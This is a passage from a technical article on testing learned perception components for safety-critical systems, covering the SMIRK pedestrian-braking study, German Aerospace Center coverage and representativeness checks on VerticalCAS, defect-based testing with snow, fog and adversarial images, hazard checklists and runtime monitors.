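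The simulation scripts covered more than the requirements specified. In 560 scenarios, pedestrians cross the road from either side, with every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In another 56, they walk or run along the road. Borg and colleagues ran all 616 scenarios with each of the eight pedestrian figures, giving 4,928 runs. The full SMIRK dataset therefore contains every combination of side, speed, angle and distance for the crossing scenarios.

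No single data set contains all the human figures. The network trained on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in a business suit. The only child and the only construction worker appear in the final test. This split is a good way to check whether the network can recognise new people, but three figures are very few, however many images show them.

Judging whether test data is balanced requires deciding which distribution it should match. Children and young people make up 23 percent of Sweden's population but 12 percent of the pedestrians who die in collisions with vehicles. One of the eight pedestrian figures in SMIRK's data is a child, a share of 12.5 percent. Borg and colleagues deliberately stayed close to the distribution of deaths, then raised the share of women for fairness. The resulting data gives extra weight to people whom accidents kill more often,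 but it would need reweighting before anyone could use it to estimate a failure rate on the road.

The tests of the whole braking system come closest to combinatorial testing. Six features, including the pedestrian's appearance and direction and the car's speed, allow 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues used a tool to choose 25 scenarios. These scenarios can't cover every pair of feature values, as they say, because six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list contains 21 of the 30 and omits, for example, a child moving straight towards the car.

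SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed it. Borg and colleagues then repeated the scenarios with the numerical values randomly changed by up to 10 percent, again successfully.

### A failure hidden between two subgroups

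Borg and colleagues also broke down the final test results by distance, speed, sex, age and whether part of the person lay outside the image, one feature at a time. The construction worker is the only member of the male group in the final test, so the results for that group describe him alone.

| Final-test images | Number | Missed by network alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
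| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The safety cage adds 2,762 misses, all at less than 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involve the construction worker. The three figures go through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close images, or roughly 30,700. With the cage, SMIRK therefore misses him in about 8 percent of those images. This exceeds the 7 percent limit, which the system meets overall only because it rarely misses the other two figures at that distance.

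Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and SMIRK met them. The results for close pedestrians and for the worker are each within the limit, so the problem appears only when the two features are examined together. The likely cause is that the safety cage, which was trained on the same three figures as the network, treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance, but the requirement sets no separate limit for each appearance.

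SMIRK is worse at detecting people at the edge of the image, missing 16 percent of them without the cage and 22 percent with it. Borg and colleagues record this as a known weakness. The average over all close pedestrians still meets the limit because such images are rare.

### The German Aerospace Center's method

The SMIRK team could choose its own grid. An applicant to EASA has to show that nothing relevant is missing, and in April 2026 researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a way to do it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* sets out five steps:

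1. Grouping merges related features. For example, type and intensity of precipitation can become one feature, provided that a check finds no dangerous difference hidden inside the group.
2. Dependency analysis separates relationships that follow exactly from physics from those that people can only estimate from data.
3. Constraints remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter. Removing combinations merely because they are improbable requires the regulator's consent.
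4. Binning cuts each remaining feature into intervals, with finer ones where a small change affects safety more.
5. The coverage check counts the combinations of intervals that contain at least one recorded data point and lists the rest. Coverage is sufficient only at 100 percent.

This is the combinatorial coverage of the earlier sections with t equal to the number of features, so it requires every full combination. The method handles features that can be placed on a scale, for instance by converting times of day into light levels, but purely categorical features need separate treatment.

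The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its network receives flight variables directly as numbers: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. There are no images, so nobody has to decide whether a scene counts as foggy. The data consist of 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations.

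Five variables were few enough to skip the grouping step. For the altitude constraint, the researchers assumed that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute. A near collision means a vertical gap under 100 feet, so with τ seconds left the largest gap that can still become dangerous is

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

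With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so the method removes every state with a larger gap. With more than about 26 seconds left, the limit reaches the edge of the ODD and removes nothing. A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

| Combinations of intervals | Number |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Without the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
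| Without encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart | 96,000 |
| Without gaps too large to close in time | 76,416 |
| Covered by the recorded states | 2,001 |

The two constraints cut the space by 60 percent, from 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Coverage fell from 3.36 percent to 2.62 percent, because the constraints removed an even larger share of the combinations that the data covered. The researchers expected low coverage, since the simulations weren't designed for it. If 1.97 million independent states had been drawn uniformly at random from the 192,000 combinations, only about seven combinations would have been missing on average. The recorded states aren't independent, because they come from simulated flights in which each moment closely resembles the next.

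The paper claims that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from how fast the aircraft can move. It is less convincing for the constraint that excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which accounts for most of the 60 percent. An aircraft descending away from another can start climbing, and a faulty network might advise the pilot to do so. The earlier step of fixing two variables removed far more, 99.7 percent of the original space. As a result, the remaining combinations include none in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

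A combination also counts as covered after a single data point, whether or not the network gave the right advice. The researchers acknowledge this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Checking proportions before combinations

In August 2026 the same group added a check of representativeness, to be done before the completeness check. Stefani and colleagues argue that developers repair a faulty distribution by adding data, which changes the set of combinations and would invalidate an earlier completeness check. Data added to fill missing combinations also change the distribution. One extra state for each of the 74,415 missing combinations would enlarge the recorded set by less than 4 percent and hardly matter. In a test set of a thousand images, the additions could outnumber the original data, and the developers would need the operational weights described earlier.

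The developers first choose a target distribution for each variable. They should take it from real operation if they can, then from representative simulations, then from physical assumptions and finally from expert judgment. Stefani and colleagues used expert judgment and engineering assumptions, because the study was a demonstration. They cut most variables into 100 intervals and compared the data with the target by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

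D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of interval x and Q(x) its share in the data. The result is zero if the two distributions match, and values below 0.15 count as good. An empty interval would make D infinite, so the researchers give it a share of one in a million. Even then, a single empty interval with a target share of 1 percent adds about 0.09.

Stefani and colleagues required at least one data point in every interval, and then a good match to the target distribution. Four of the eight variables from VerticalCAS and a related system for horizontal manoeuvres passed. The altitude difference in VerticalCAS filled 90 percent of its intervals but scored 1.04, a clear failure, because the recorded aircraft were mostly within 500 feet of each other in altitude and the target distribution was much wider. Stefani and colleagues concede that the target may be wrong here,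 since real encounters also concentrate at small differences.

Altitude did better on their second measure, Cramér's V, with a value of 0.17, which they rate as good. This value doesn't fit the printed formula, V = √(χ²/n), where χ² is a standard measure of mismatch and n is the number of data points. For the time variable they report V = 0.0013. With at most 1.97 million points, χ² would then be at most about 3.5. But they also report that the statistical test firmly rejected this variable, which requires a χ² above 123 with 100 intervals. The published values probably include a further division by the number of intervals. Without it, V for altitude would be about ten times as large and would also fail.

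The method checks each variable separately, so it accepts data sets with correct marginal distributions but a wrong joint distribution, as in the earlier fog and night examples. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to the completeness check, but a combination passes that check if it occurs just once. A common combination can therefore be much too rare in the data and still pass both checks.

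### Collecting tests that make the component fail

Sahu and Carlan start from failures instead. In ordinary software, defect-based testing uses a list of typical mistakes, such as division by zero, to find inputs likely to expose them. Sahu and Carlan adapt this to learned components in four steps. Testers first choose a measure of data quality, such as the k-projection coverage of Cheng and colleagues, and apply it to the test set. If the result is too low, they add data. They then check whether the component does worse on the added data, which would expose a weakness. Finally, they repeat the process with another measure.

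They tried it on a component that recognises stop signs, using a German collection of traffic-sign images, and on one that marks railway tracks. The score for the tracks is the average overlap between the regions the network marks and the true ones, so higher is better.

| Component | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% with snow |
| Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% with unusual activity inside the network |
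| Overlap for railway scenes | 57.68% | 43.87% with fog |
| Overlap for railway scenes | 57.89% | under 5% with random noise |

In a further test, small changes to other images, designed to make the network mistake them for stop signs, succeeded 25.82 percent of the time.

The railway result shows that a high coverage figure can be misleading when the list of labels is incomplete. The original test images contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. But the list left out fog, in which the component does much worse, and the images showed only sunny, rainy or cloudy weather.

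Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow, fog and noise to existing images because collecting real ones would have taken too much work. Some of the decline may come from snow that looks unlike real snow. Their test for a good addition can't rule this out, because an unrealistic or unrecognisable image also makes a component fail. The concern is greatest for the 98.33 percent figure, because software designed the images behind it to produce unusual patterns inside the network. Someone would have to check whether a person can still see a stop sign in them.

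Even with realistic snow, testers would have to weight these results by how often it snows before using them to estimate a failure rate on the road.

### Finding features that nobody listed

Fog was easy to add because people already knew about it. Hazard checklists help people find less obvious conditions. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, adapts a method from the chemical industry to computer vision. Analysts list the parameters of every part of the scene and the camera system, then combine each parameter with guide words that describe a deviation. In Sahu and Carlan's example, combining the intensity of a light source with "more" suggests that lit objects will be overexposed. "Less" would suggest an unlit road, and applying "other than" to a pedestrian's posture might lead someone to think of a wheelchair.

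People using the checklist have to consider each parameter, including those that seem harmless. The checklist doesn't show how often a deviation occurs or whether the component fails on it, and a parameter missing from the list produces no suggestions. SMIRK provides a little evidence that structured human review finds gaps. Two of its four robustness requirements, on the size and appearance of pedestrians, were added to the specification only after a formal inspection.

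Automated searches start from test results instead of a list. If the images have labels, software can compute the failure rate for every pair or triple of labels and list the worst combinations. Such a search would have combined distance with appearance in SMIRK's final test and found the construction worker. Without labels, software can group images that a network represents with similar vectors and look for groups with many failures. A person then has to work out what the images in a group have in common, and may find a new feature to add to the domain model.

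Searching many groups for weak performance also produces false alarms. If each harmless pair has a 5 percent chance of being flagged as weak, a search of 321 pairs, as in the Bosch street scene, will flag about 16 harmless ones. Testers should confirm each finding on new images.

The 2026 aerospace papers automate a related task, finding where data are thin. The April software listed the missing combinations so that developers can build new scenarios from them. The August analysis traced the altitude mismatch to differences between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet, where the data contain far fewer encounters than the target. Both results show where to test next, but developers still have to run the network there to learn whether it fails.

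### Monitors, limits on use and data from the field

Some conditions will remain untested, but developers can try to catch them while the system is running. A runtime monitor compares each input with the training data and blocks the component's output if the input differs too much from that data.

Sahu and Carlan tested a filter that checks for unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. The network missed 32.6 percent of stop signs in the snowy images, but only 7.9 percent in the snowy images that the filter let through. The filter must have blocked at least 27 percent of all snowy images to achieve this, even if the network would have got every blocked image wrong. It did little against the deliberately altered images, where the error rate fell from 25.82 to about 22.5 percent.

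Rejecting a detector's output makes a system safer only if the system can then do something safe. A car that rejects its stop-sign detector's output can slow down. SMIRK's safety cage only prevents braking, which is correct if the object is a cube but dangerous if it is a construction worker. The cage blocked every basic shape in the final test. Once it rejects an object, it treats that object as unfamiliar from then on. If it wrongly rejected a pedestrian in 1 percent of images, independently each time, it would reject about a third of pedestrians at least once in four seconds at ten images per second.

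The failures a monitor catches also depend on its input. Borg and colleagues first gave their monitor the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but didn't separate basic shapes from people. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, which worked for shapes at least 10 metres away but was unreliable at closer range, so they switched it off there. No monitor of this kind will reliably catch failures on inputs that look familiar, and in the experiment with rotated digits most errors involved only familiar pairs.

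Limits on the ODD reduce the range of conditions that developers must test. SMIRK operates only in clear daylight, on rural single-lane roads, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian, so its developers never had to test whether it detects a child in fog at night. Its requirements also apply only up to 80 metres, a distance the car covers in about four seconds at 70 km/h. Of the 4,329 images in which SMIRK misses the child, 4,035 show him farther away than that. But a limit protects people only if the car or its driver detects when conditions leave the ODD, such as when fog forms during a drive.

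Field data can reveal conditions that nobody listed or simulated. Sahu and Carlan suggest using failures that get past the monitor to measure the remaining risk, and adding them to the next test set. But a component leaves no record of a pedestrian it never detected. A car with SMIRK's design could save every case in which the radar detects an object on a collision course and the camera finds no person. Most of these objects would be harmless, and people would have to search the saved cases for missed pedestrians. Neither study tried this, since SMIRK has run only in a simulator and Sahu and Carlan worked with existing images.
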